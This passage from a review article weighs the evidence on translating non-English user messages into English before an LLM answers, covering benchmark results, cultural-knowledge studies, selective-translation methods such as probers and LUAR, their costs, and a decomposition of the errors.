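The first three scores are percentages of correct answers. The others measure how many words the output shares with a reference answer, which could penalise translation unfairly. In the two passage-finding tests, the correct answer is a phrase from the original passage, and translating the output back from English may produce a synonym. The team dropped questions whose answers changed when translated into English and back, then scored everything again in English. The large model still did better with the original text on all three written tasks.

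When the large model's Uzbek summaries were scored in Uzbek, they got 7.2 with translation and 25.8 without. When they were scored in English, they got 26.2 and 29.3, so most of the apparent damage arose after the model had written its summary. Uzbek is written in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and the translator may have used a different one from the news site.

BeleBele covers the most languages, and its individual scores show where each method works.

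| Language | Small model, translated | Small model, original | Large model, translated | Large model, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 87.1% | 89.6% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Swahili | 79.2% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 93.6% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 59.1% | 72.3% | 65.7% | 86.7% |
| Zulu | 64.1% | 60.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Yoruba | 51.2% | 49.3% | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Lingala | 62.7% | 46.0% | 70.8% | 62.4% |
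| Bambara | 44.6% | 32.1% | 50.8% | 40.2% |

In Zulu and Yoruba, translation helped the small model and hurt the large one. With Hindi written in Latin letters, the problem was clearly the translator. The large model scored almost as well on it as on ordinary Hindi (88.7%), but its score dropped 21 points when it was given Google Translate's English version instead. Many people type Hindi this way, so a chat service would often run into this problem.

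Across all the tests, the large model did consistently better with the original text in 94 of the 108 languages. Intrator and colleagues list seven languages, all low-resource, in which translation was consistently better: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga. Quechua's place on the list is doubtful because it appeared in only one test, where the large model scored 69.4% with either method. Results for the remaining seven languages were mixed.

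The team also argued that averages had made translation look better than it was. In earlier results for GPT-4 on XCOPA, translation had the higher average, 90.6% against 89.7%, but direct inference scored higher in 67% of the languages and translation in only 22%. Large gains in a few languages had raised translation's average, much as Korean did in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The reverse happened with the small PaLM 2 model on XQuAD. Large gains in Chinese and Thai gave the original text a slightly higher average, but when the answers were scored in English, the model did better with translation in seven of the ten languages.

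These results are now dated. They cover one family of models, and some of the researchers worked for the company that built it. Two of them, Goldenberg and Aizenberg (2024), drew a fairly modest conclusion for general readers in *Pre-translation vs. direct inference in multilingual LLM applications*, writing that newer models remove the need for translation "for certain languages".

The findings also agree with Wu and colleagues' 2026 results more than the headlines suggest. In that study, translation added almost nothing once the instructions were in English, and the instructions for PaLM 2 were in English too.

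### From standard tests to real messages

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, asked whether the value of translating into English depends on the kind of question and model. They first tested two models trained mostly on English text, ChatGPT (a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5) and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat, in 24 languages. The six standard tests included mathematics, paraphrase detection and summarising.

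Google Translate gave the best overall results on these tests. It raised ChatGPT's average from 59.6 to 61.4 in high-resource languages and from 49.6 to 59.0 in low-resource ones, compared with leaving the question in its original language and asking the model to reason in English. Llama 2 gained 5 and 18 points respectively. Summarising was an exception for ChatGPT, which scored 33.3 in high-resource languages with the original article and a plain English instruction, and 30.6 with translation. That test used news articles written in each language, whereas most of the others were translated from English.

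The team then sampled up to 100 real requests in each of ten languages from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. They ran each request with and without translation and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 10. In Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, ChatGPT's answers to the original messages scored higher more often than its answers to the translations. In low-resource languages, the better method varied. Llama 2 did better with translation in every language.

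GPT-4o also labelled between 30% and 74% of the requests, depending on the language, as needing local cultural knowledge. Those figures are probably too high. In the published example, GPT-4o labelled a request as needing knowledge of Chinese culture when the user only wanted help polishing a scene in which one character answers email instead of helping the other move things. The comparison of answers does not depend on these labels, but it does depend on GPT-4o rating answers fairly in ten languages.

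To test questions that depend more clearly on culture, Liu and colleagues used the language and social science questions in M3Exam, a collection of real school exams written in each language. They added two models built to be strong in both Chinese and English, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and 01.AI's Yi-34B-Chat. Translation lowered both models' scores on the Chinese questions. It raised Llama 2's scores in every language and had mixed effects on ChatGPT's.

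The Chinese-centred models also gained little from translation on school mathematics, where culture hardly matters. The paper reports a 37-point gain for ChatGPT from translation over a plain Chinese prompt, but only the translated version included a request to work step by step. The scores below are a fairer comparison because the model reasoned step by step in English both with and without translation.

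| Model | Chinese maths problem, original | Chinese maths problem, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 38.0% | 54.8% |
| ChatGPT | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 81.6% | 81.6% |

ChatGPT's gain from translation shrinks to 6 points, and Qwen's disappears. The better a model already was at Chinese problems, the less it gained. In their 2025 version, Liu and colleagues conclude that translating into English "is not universally optimal", a narrower claim than saying that services should stop translating.

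### A proverb that does not survive

Liu and colleagues illustrate the risk with an exam question about a Swahili proverb. Such a question can go wrong with, for example, the well-known saying *Haba na haba hujaza kibaba*, which means roughly "little by little fills the measure" (a *kibaba* is a traditional measure for grain). Suppose an exam gives the first four words and asks the pupil to choose the last from *kibaba* and three other containers.

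Suppose a user asks a model to complete the Swahili proverb *Haba na haba hujaza ...* from four options. In Swahili, the model can answer by remembering the proverb, and the rhyme between *haba* and *kibaba* helps. A translator produces something like "Little by little fills the ...", followed by "measure", "basket", "pot" and "bucket". English has no fixed saying of this form, and the translation loses the rhyme, so all four options make sense and the question no longer has a single answer. A bilingual checker might still approve the text, because each word is a fair translation. A clever model might guess that the line was a Swahili proverb and work backwards, but it would need some sign that the user had written in Swahili.

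Other questions lose only their setting in translation. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese question about flowers in late August. To answer it, a model must work out which Chinese festival falls then, recall its customs and know what different flowers mean. The test's writers left out explicit hints about the country because real users seldom state it. The Chinese text still points towards China, but in English the same question could come from anywhere, and a model might recommend whatever is in bloom. A service could repair much of this by telling the model where the user is, though that would not bring back the proverb.

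### Checking claims in fifteen languages

Fact-checking is a harder case because a claim may be about local matters but simply worded. In *A Comparative Study of Translation Bias and Accuracy*, Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024) gave models 600 claims from each of five language families and had them label each one on a five-step scale from true to false, without looking anything up. They compared direct inference with translation by the model itself and by Google Translate.

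All six large language models did best with direct inference on Romance claims (French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese) and Slavic claims (Serbian, Russian and Polish). Five of the six also did best with it on Turkic claims (Turkish and Azerbaijani), but all six did better with translation on Georgian claims. The paper concludes that direct inference suits high-resource languages and translation suits low-resource ones. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model cast doubt on this conclusion, especially when compared with the score from always choosing the most common label.

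| Language group | Always the most common label | Model | Original | Self-translated | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 29.7% | GPT-4o | 30.8% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.8% | 22.5% | 20.5% |
| Slavic | 31.0% | GPT-4o | 33.2% | 32.5% | 26.8% |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B | 36.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Turkic | 20.0% | GPT-4o | 26.5% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B | 25.7% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
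| Georgian | 20.0% | GPT-4o | 4.7% | 21.8% | 21.2% |
| | | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 20.7% |

The models were barely better than that simple program in most groups, so the test provides little evidence about how useful either method is for fact-checking. Llama got none of the 600 Georgian claims right in the original language, although always giving the same label would have got 120 right. Poor Georgian could reduce a model to guessing, but hardly to zero, so a fault in how the team matched Georgian labels to answers seems more likely. With translation, both models scored about what guessing would give, so the Georgian scores are weak evidence that translation helps.

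In five Indian languages, including Hindi and Bengali, GPT-4o's score rose from 25% with the original claims to 30% with self-translation. These results also call for caution, because two of the Llama rows exactly duplicate other results, which suggests copying errors.

Llama's large losses in the Romance and Slavic groups are harder to dismiss, though lost meaning may not be the only cause. The model may also have been less likely to judge a political claim once it was in English. The smallest Llama model gave no usable verdict on 85 of the original Romance claims, but on 312 of the English translations it had made of them. It also gave none on 227 of the 600 claims originally written in English.

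### Local knowledge in newer models

Later comparisons used questions about local matters that people wrote in each language. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 per language from popular Wikipedia pages on topics such as a singer little known outside Sweden. Human translators put the questions from 30 languages into English, so crude machine-translation errors cannot explain the difference in answers.

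Asking in the original language rather than in English raised the score by 6.1 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. These gains are sizeable, since the best model averaged only 34%. Both versions of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, did better in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to gain 24 points, but that figure is suspect because a program marked answers correct only if they matched the expected wording exactly, and chat models strayed from the required format most often in English.

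In terms of the trade-off formula, Gemini and GPT-4o had a higher aN than aE on these questions. Even careful human translation lowered their scores, so a better translator would not solve the problem. The models had probably learned the facts from text in the local language and could not fully recall them when asked in English.

Lin and colleagues found a similar gap on *CulturALL*, which has 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 14 languages. People wrote some of the questions and checked others that GPT-4o had drafted. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.5% correctly in the original language and 36.4% in English translation. The team had removed questions that every tested system answered correctly in the original language, which should, if anything, have narrowed the gap. However, the English questions may have led the model to search English pages, where local information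 is scarcer, so part of the 8-point gap could come from searching rather than understanding.

The local language does not always give the best results. *CUS-QA* (2025) tested open models on questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Czech generally worked best for questions about Czechia, but English worked better than Slovak for Slovakia and better than Ukrainian for Ukraine. Llama 3 models even answered questions about Slovakia better in Czech than in Slovak.

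In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation for these mixed results. A model may know more about Nepal when asked in Nepali and still score lower than it does in English, because it reads Nepali less well. To separate the two effects, they tested about 80 models in 13 languages on general and culture-specific questions, each in English and in the local language. Native speakers checked the English versions of the cultural questions.

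The team estimated each model's ability, θ, from the chance that it answers a question of difficulty b correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

This puts easy and hard sets of questions on one scale. For each model they then calculated

- **GlobalGap**, its ability in the local language minus its ability in English, on general questions
- **LocalGap**, the same difference on cultural questions
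- **KnowledgeGap** = LocalGap − GlobalGap, the local language's advantage once general skill is taken out.

| Languages, from fewest to most resources | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

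If a model correctly answers half of the general questions and half of the cultural ones in English, it would correctly answer about 23% of the general questions and 43% of the cultural ones in Telugu or Nepali. In the last group of languages, it would correctly answer about 37% and 55%. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language that the team reported in detail.

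The KnowledgeGap may be somewhat too large. The general questions were translated from English into the local languages, and the cultural questions from the local languages into English. Any harm from translation would therefore lower the GlobalGap and raise the LocalGap, and both changes increase the KnowledgeGap. A developer choosing a method today should look at the LocalGap anyway, because it compares the scores users would actually get.

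The four recent commercial models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had a positive LocalGap in most languages, so direct inference was usually the better choice for cultural questions. On general questions, every model in the detailed results still did better in English. This only partly supports translating first, because the English questions were clean originals, while a pipeline would have to work from a translation of the local version. The prompts were also entirely in the local language, and most models had no chance to reason before answering.

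Zhang and colleagues put the country's name before each cultural question in both languages. The advantage they found therefore does not come from the question's language indicating where the user lives, as it might with the question about flowers.

### The languages that still gain

One objection is that this evidence favours people who already have good language technology. For most of the lower-resource languages in Zhang and colleagues' study, English was the better choice on average, even for local questions. The study also excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, and translation might matter most for those models. Never translating would give a Lingala speaker using PaLM 2 worse answers than translation could.

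Defenders of direct inference reply that fewer languages benefit from translation than people assume. Of the 60 low-resource languages in Intrator and colleagues' study, more than 85% did better without translation on the large version of PaLM 2. In 63%, the improvement was above 5%. Translation also helped in fewer languages when the model was stronger. On BeleBele, it gave better results in 26% of languages for the small version of PaLM 2 and in under 5% for the large one.

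Their second answer is that translation software is often poor for the same languages. Even with translation, the large model scored only 51% in Bambara, up from 40%, on a test where guessing gives 25%. The team could test translation on only 104 of BeleBele's 122 language varieties, because Google Translate did not support the other 18. The tests may also have inflated earlier results in translation's favour. Etxaniz and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests were human translations, which can distort results for methods that use machine translation.

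Finally, defenders argue that if a model reads a language poorly, the model should be fixed. If it already has the knowledge, as Zhang and colleagues argue, better training in the language should bring it out. The team tested five models that other developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five did better on cultural questions in the language they were adapted to than in English, whereas general-purpose models on average did worse in each of these languages than in English, or about the same.

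None of those four languages has as little text available as Bambara or Lingala, and adapting a model takes data and money that a small service may not have. Until someone does that work, the service has to answer Lingala speakers with the model it has. In Lingala, the large PaLM 2 model scored 8 points higher with translation than without it, and the small one scored 17 points higher.

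## The case for translating only when it helps

With the large PaLM 2 model, translation improved answers in Lingala and made them worse in Zulu. Because of results like these, a third group of developers decides case by case whether to translate. Some choose which parts of a prompt to translate, which they can decide once, when they design the service. Others decide for each message, so the service needs some sign each time that the model would do better with English.

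### Which parts of a prompt to leave alone

Mondshine and colleagues compared partly translated prompts in 35 languages, with about 11 languages for each of four tasks. The tasks were answering a question from a passage, listing the people, places and organisations named in a text, summarising a news article, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task and language, the team used 250 items and tried up to 24 combinations of translated and untranslated parts. They used Google Translate for the prompts and, where necessary, to translate the outputs into the language of the correct answers before marking. Most of the analysis covers GPT-3.5 Turbo, with further tests on Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral and the multilingual model BLOOMZ. All four models are now well out of date.

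The first two tasks are extractive, meaning the answer consists of words taken from the context. Summarising is generative, because the model writes new text. The advice for GPT-3.5 differs between extractive and generative tasks.

| Part of the prompt | Extractive tasks | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Slightly better in English | Better in English, most clearly in low-resource languages |
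| Context | Leave in the source language | Little difference |
| Examples | Leave in the source language | Little difference |
| Output | Source language, though English also worked for listing names in low-resource languages | Source language for high-resource languages; English, translated back, for low-resource ones |

The finding about context has the strongest support. In the extractive tasks, leaving the context in the source language correlated with the score at about 0.33 on average, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. For summarising and comparing sentences, the average was 0.05. The advantage of the original context also held for the other models, but the results for summarising showed no clear pattern across models.

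This preference may come partly from scoring that penalises synonyms, as in the PaLM 2 tests. But a changed word can also matter to a service's users. Someone who asks which medicine is on a Hindi prescription needs the name as the doctor wrote it.

The advice on output is less reliable because the models often didn't write in the requested language. GPT-3.5 did so 56% of the time when answering questions, 60% when listing names and 96% when summarising.

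Mondshine and colleagues also report that the best combination beat a fully English prompt in 92% of languages and a fully source-language prompt in 90%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team picked the best combination after seeing the scores, and both fixed prompts were among the candidates, so the winner could not score below either. The best score is also partly due to luck. If 24 equally good prompts each had a 60% chance of answering any of 250 questions correctly, and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 66%. Luck probably raised the best score by less than this in the study, since all the prompts were tested on the same questions.

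Some of the largest gains are also so large because the fixed prompt failed almost completely. For questions in Malayalam, the best combination scored 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports this as a 600% improvement over the fully English prompt, so the English prompt must have scored about 0.07.

A service that prompts its model in English can apply this advice by keeping its English instructions, leaving the user's text untranslated when the answer must come from that text, and considering drafting in English when a user wants a summary in a low-resource language. The service would need to identify the type of request, which many services already do.

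### Asking the model to choose

The simplest way to decide whether to translate each message is to ask the model. Wu and colleagues gave it the question and the name of its language, then asked how confident it was in that language, how complex the question was and whether translation would help. The model ended its reply by choosing how to handle the question, then answered it that way, doing any translating itself.

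Asking the model whether to translate scored 82.8% on average across ten languages, compared with 84.0% for always translating. Most of the difference comes from Korean, where the native prompt was probably faulty. The model may have judged its Korean correctly and still lost marks whenever it chose that prompt. Without Korean, the gap shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.4. Spanish was the only language in which asking the model beat always translating, by 0.2 points.

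Smaller models are much less accurate at reporting whether they have understood a question. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* describes a test in which Qwen3-4B solved a problem and then reported whether it had understood the question. If not, it tried again with an English translation by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On school mathematics in Yoruba, the model scored 5.1% this way and 78.4% with a translation of every question, so it must have reported understanding almost all the questions it got wrong.

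Offering the translator as a tool worked better, raising the Yoruba score to 29.3%, but it still didn't work well. Across four tests in ten languages, the model used the tool for 9.9% of questions and averaged 48.7%, compared with 44.9% without translation and 55.4% with every question translated.

### Choosing between two finished answers

Wu and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to choose between two of the model's answers to each question, one written with the native prompt and the other with the translated prompt. They trained it only on questions where exactly one answer was correct, because the others give no reason to prefer either answer.

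The classifier used four kinds of information:

- the language and subject of the question
- how many digits and punctuation marks the question contained
- qualities of each response, such as rare words, names, grammar and sentence structure
- how closely the question, the response and the final answer matched one another, in wording and in meaning.

By the team's measure of importance, word overlap accounted for 34% of the classifier's decisions with DeepSeek and 57% with Llama, more than any other feature. The classifier therefore depends heavily on evidence available only after the model has answered.

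The table compares it with the much simpler rule of using whichever method scored better in each language. Wu and colleagues did not test that rule, but its results can be calculated from their scores.

| Method | DeepSeek, Global-MMLU | DeepSeek, MMLU-ProX | Llama, Global-MMLU | Llama, MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the native prompt | 72.5% | 69.2% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| Always translate | 81.7% | 77.7% | 72.0% | 53.9% |
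| Better method for each language | 81.8% | 77.7% | 72.7% | 57.3% |
| Classifier | 82.3% | 77.9% | 73.1% | 58.5% |
| Better answer always picked | 88.3% | 82.6% | 80.1% | 65.4% |

DeepSeek scored 0.6 points higher on the main test with selective translation than with translation throughout. The strongest evidence for selection comes from Llama on the harder test, where translation helped some languages and hurt others by similar amounts. The classifier beat both fixed methods there by more than four points, although the simple rule would have achieved most of that gain. But on XCOPA, the cause-and-effect test, Llama scored lower with the classifier (93.5%) than with translation throughout (94.5%).

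A better classifier could not gain all of the six points that remain below the 88.3% ceiling, because two attempts at a question will include a correct answer more often than one, even if they use the same prompt. A model that guesses twice among four options is right at least once 44% of the time. The team would have needed to run one prompt twice and compare the results to find out how much of the ceiling comes from having two languages.

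Generating both answers also removes the usual reason for translating selectively, because the service still pays for the translated route on every message. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training a model to choose the route using only the question.

### Looking for signs of misunderstanding

A reasoning model's trace often shows more clearly than its reply whether it understood the question. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* gives the example of a Swahili problem in which a family adopts 7 kittens, one of their cats has three times that many, and another has 12, for a total of 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. The trace from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contained repeated questions about what the Swahili meant. The model took three times 12 instead of three times 7 and answered 55, with no sign of doubt in its reply.

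Kang and colleagues built a detector for cases like this. To get training examples, they ran each question through the model with and without its reference English version. They counted a question as misunderstood if the model answered correctly only with the English, and as understood if it answered correctly without it. They discarded questions the model got wrong both ways, because those might be too hard.

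The team compared several detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of misunderstood questions a detector flags and the share of understood questions it doesn't flag. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Detector | School mathematics | Science and mathematics exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at each language's usual failure rate | 66.2% | 55.4% |
| Asking the model whether it understood | 61.6% | 59.3% |
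| GPT-4.1-mini reading the trace | 71.7% | 55.6% |
| The model's average confidence in each token | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| A trained text classifier reading the question and trace | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| A small network reading the model's internal state | 85.5% | 77.3% |

On school mathematics, asking the model was worse than guessing from the language. The last detector, a prober, uses the numbers inside the model at the final token of the trace to predict whether the model misunderstood. It was the best detector on both tests.

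In Kang and colleagues' method, Selective Translation, GPT-4.1 translates only the questions that the prober flags. The model then starts again with the English version at the beginning of its reasoning and the original question still in the prompt. On school mathematics, this raised Qwen3-4B's average from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating 19.3% of questions. The average was 89.4% when every question was translated. The prober flagged 86% of Swahili questions, 38% of Telugu ones and under 4% of German ones.

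Translating 20.8% of the exam questions raised the average only from 72.7% to 74.3%, while translating all of them raised it to 76.5%. Selective translation therefore achieved less than half the gain of full translation, though the paper describes the two results as close. The school mathematics result may overstate how well the detector works, because the detector was trained on the same kind of question.

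The stronger gpt-oss-20b had little room to improve. Translating only when it helps raised its school mathematics score from 88.0% to 88.9%, compared with 87.9% for translating everything, and barely changed its exam score.

### Teaching a model to call a translator

A prober acts after the model has finished a first attempt. LUAR (Language Understanding Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning), the method in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, instead trains the model itself to stop during its reasoning and request a translation.

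The training needs a label that marks whether translation is useful for a given question. The model attempts the question four times from the original text and four times with the reference English version. If d is the share of correct answers from the original and t the share with English, the usefulness label u is

u = 1 if t ≥ d + 0.5, and u = 0 otherwise.

If the model solves a question in one of four attempts in Swahili and three of four in English, the question gets a label of 1, because 0.75 is at least 0.25 + 0.5. If it solves the Swahili version twice instead, the label is 0. Four attempts give a noisy measure. If the true chance of success is 50% in both languages, the label will still be 1 about 14% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the labels may vary with the sample.

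The first stage of training teaches the model how to call the translator, using the model's own correct answers to about 10,000 mathematics questions in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. If English gave the model any advantage on a question, the training example begins with a scripted remark that parts of the question are hard to understand, followed by a call to the translator. Otherwise, the example solves the question directly. This rule is looser than the usefulness label, so the training examples include plenty of calls.

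The second stage teaches the model when to request a translation. It uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to each question, deciding each time whether to request a translation, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. For the kitten problem, where the correct answer is 40, the rewards would be as follows.

| Answer | Route | Translation labelled useful? | Reward |
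|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | With the translator | Yes | 1.1 |
| 40 | Directly | Either | 1.0 |
| 40 | With the translator | No | 0.9 |
| 55 | Either | Either | 0 |

A correct answer always earns a higher reward than a wrong one, so skipping a translation the model needed doesn't raise its reward. The bonus and penalty are small, but GRPO can magnify their effect because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If all eight answers are correct, four of them used the translator, and the label is 0, the average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The direct answers then score +1 and the translated ones −1, so when both routes work, a difference of 0.1 in reward pushes the model firmly towards the direct one. If all eight answers use the same route, the method drops the adjustment.

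The model averaged 54.4% with the full LUAR reward and did worse with simpler ones. Rewarded only for correct answers, it called the translator more and more often during training and averaged 53.1%. A fixed penalty of 0.1 per call discouraged calls too strongly, and the average was 50.3%.

### Results in languages the training left out

Across four tests in ten languages, LUAR raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 46.0% with standard GRPO to 54.4%, while translating about a fifth of the questions. Almost all of this gain comes from translation, since in English, where there is nothing to translate, the two methods differ by only half a point on average.

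LUAR's training included no Yoruba or Zulu.

| Language and test | Original model | Standard GRPO | LUAR | Original model, every question translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba, school mathematics | 8.5% | 11.2% | 56.3% | 78.4% |
| Zulu, school mathematics | 8.0% | 6.7% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| Yoruba, exam questions | 42.3% | 38.8% | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| Zulu, exam questions | 41.0% | 40.1% | 65.2% | 68.4% |

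The mathematics scores are probably too favourable, because GPT-4.1 translated those questions from English into Yoruba and Zulu and then translated them back during the test. On the exam questions, which human reviewers had checked, LUAR raised the Yoruba score by only 4.4 of a possible 22 points.

Results were better in Zulu, perhaps because it belongs to the same Bantu family as Swahili, which was in the training. In Telugu, another language the training left out, LUAR raised the school mathematics score by 1.3 points, where full translation would have added 15, and it did not raise the exam score. So the model's ability to detect when it needs translation carried over to some new languages but not to others.

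The model did distinguish to some extent between questions in the same language. It called the translator for 61% of the Yoruba questions that the original model could solve only with English, and for 23% of those the original model could solve directly. In Zulu, the figures were 94% and 59%.

LUAR's average is also close to the 55.4% for translating every question, but that comparison favours LUAR because LUAR had extra training in mathematics, while the full-translation score comes from the original model. Even in English, where translation plays no part, LUAR scored 30.9% on the hardest mathematics questions and the original model scored 23.2%.

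A limit on the length of answers may account for much of it. The LUAR tests stopped each answer at 12,288 tokens. When Kang and colleagues tested the same model on the same English questions with a limit of 32,768, it scored 53.9%. Many answers in the LUAR tests were probably cut off, and LUAR's training shortened the reasoning by more than a quarter. On school mathematics and the exam questions, where shorter reasoning mattered less, LUAR scored 5.7 and 4.5 points below full translation.

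On the larger Qwen3-8B model, the average gain over standard GRPO was half as large, at 4.2 points. There the older prober scored higher than LUAR on school mathematics (83.9% to 80.4%) and on the exam questions (75.4% to 70.1%), while LUAR scored higher on the two harder sets of mathematics questions.

### A plain rule by language

These methods need to do better than always translating messages in a fixed list of languages. None of the papers tests such a list, but their scores for each language show how well it would work.

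Kang and colleagues class two of their ten languages, Swahili and Telugu, as low-resource. Translating every question in those two languages and none in the others would have scored 87.8% on school mathematics, compared with 88.0% for the prober, and 74.9% on the exam questions, compared with 74.3%. Both methods translate about a fifth of the questions, but choosing by language requires no detector and no second attempt.

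The LUAR tests include four low-resource languages: Swahili, Telugu, Yoruba and Zulu. Translating every question in these languages would have given the untrained Qwen3-4B model an average score of 54.3%, compared with 54.4% for LUAR. This approach would translate 40% of the questions, about twice as many as LUAR, but would need no training.

So the selectors mostly learned which languages the model handles badly. A developer can find that out by running a few hundred test questions in each language. A selector has an advantage when no such test exists, or when the service can't reliably identify the language of a message. It might also help with messages that mix languages or contain speech-recognition errors, because these vary more in difficulty than exam questions do, but the experiments did not include such messages.

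A rule by topic is harder to write. Wu and colleagues scored culturally sensitive questions separately from the rest, with English instructions throughout. On the questions labelled culturally sensitive, translating scored 81.7% and leaving the question alone scored 80.2%. On the rest, the scores were 84.8% and 85.1%. Translating everything except cultural questions seems sensible, but here it would have scored slightly lower on both kinds than doing the opposite. The test was first written in English, so the culture in question may often not be that of the language's speakers. A service would need to know whose culture a question concerns, not only that the question is cultural.

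### What selection saves

The usual argument for translating selectively is that translation costs money and takes time. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* measured both for Qwen3-4B, with GPT-4.1 as the translator.

| Method | Share translated | Cost per 1,000 questions | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 0% | $1.91 | 11.8 seconds |
| Prober, then a second attempt | 30% | $3.00 | 14.1 seconds |
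| Translate everything | 100% | $3.85 | 12.0 seconds |
| LUAR | 20.5% | $1.78 | 9.3 seconds |

Translating every question added only 0.2 seconds, because the model spent far longer reasoning than GPT-4.1 spent translating. The prober was slower than translating every question, since each question it flags needs a second attempt. These times are averages, and a Swahili speaker whose question the prober flags would wait much longer than a German speaker whose question it doesn't flag. Kang and colleagues found that a prober could decide from the first 2,048 tokens of a trace and still reach 87.6% on school mathematics, which would shorten the wait.

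LUAR costs less than no translation because its training also shortened the reasoning. If its reasoning were as long as the original model's, it would cost $2.30, still well below the price of translating everything. But the saving depends on an unusual pairing of a cheap answering model with an expensive translator. The answering model costs 20 cents per million tokens, while the translator costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $8 per million it writes. With a more expensive answering model or a cheaper translator, translation would make up a smaller share of the bill, and avoiding it would matter less.

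LUAR also has to be trained before the service opens, which took about 18 hours on two high-end graphics processors for the 4-billion-parameter model and 27 hours for the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer would have to repeat the training for each new model. Both LUAR and the prober need access to the model's internals, which a service that rents a commercial model usually lacks.

### Perfect translations and single right answers

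Both methods learned from reference English translations, which a working service doesn't have. The labels for both the prober and LUAR compare the original question with its reference English version, and LUAR's training also supplied that version whenever the model called the translator. The aim was to keep translation errors from affecting training. But this amounts to setting m to 1 in the trade-off formula, as if translation never failed. A service needs to know whether its own translator will help, errors included.

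The scores from Kang and colleagues show how much this assumption can matter. On school mathematics in Telugu, Qwen3-4B scored 69.9% without translation, 87.7% with the reference English and 80.5% with GPT-4.1's translation. A selector trained on the reference would overestimate the benefit of translation, which is about 18 points with the reference but only about 11 with GPT-4.1. With a weaker translator, it could choose to translate questions that the model would answer better in the original language. A developer could correct this by making the labels with the translator that the service will use, but would have to remake them whenever that translator changes.

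The need for a single right answer is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues' classifier, the prober and LUAR all learn from examples labeled by which route gave the correct number or option. A farmer who asks what to do about yellowing bean leaves could receive several good answers, and a worker who wants help telling an employer about an illness needs suitable wording as much as correct facts. A program can't grade replies to either message against an answer key. A developer could have another model judge the replies from the two routes and use its judgments as labels, but the selector would then learn that model's biases, including any bias toward replies that read like English.

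## Whether the model misunderstands the message or reasons badly about it

Suppose a farmer asks in Swahili how much fertiliser to buy for two and a half acres. A model can get this wrong because it misreads the Swahili, multiplies badly, or never learned the recommended amount per acre. Translating the question can fix only the misreading, because bad arithmetic and missing facts lead to a wrong answer in English too.

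People who disagree about translation therefore disagree partly about why models fail. Translating a message into English should help a great deal if models mostly misread, at least in the languages they read worst, but it adds cost and new errors for little gain if they understand the message and then reason badly. In the trade-off formula, misreading lowers only aN, the accuracy in the user's language. Weak reasoning lowers aN along with aE, the accuracy in English, so translating gains nothing.

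### Three stages and two interventions

Kang and colleagues divide a reasoning model's work into three stages. The model first understands the question, usually by restating it in English in its reasoning trace. It then reasons in English, and finally writes an answer in the user's language. In one example, Qwen3-4B wrote in its trace that a Swahili problem was confusing, ignored the condition that one orange was bad, and gave a wrong answer.

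The team used two interventions to find out how much each stage contributes to the gap. To remove misunderstanding, they began the model's trace with a scripted "I understand the question as follows", followed by the reference English version. The original question stayed in the prompt. To remove failures in writing, they took the answer from the trace instead of the final response. They had no direct way to correct the reasoning, so they attributed the rest of the gap to it.

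Let S0 be the model's accuracy in a language without any intervention, SU its accuracy with the English version supplied, ST its accuracy when the answer comes from the trace, and SUT its accuracy with both. Smax is the model's best S0 in any language, usually English. The gap for a language is

H = Smax − S0.

An intervention may have a different effect when the other one is already in place. The team therefore measured each effect both ways and took the average, a method known as a Shapley decomposition:

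φU = ½[(SU − S0) + (SUT − ST)]

φT = ½[(ST − S0) + (SUT − SU)]

φR = H − φU − φT.

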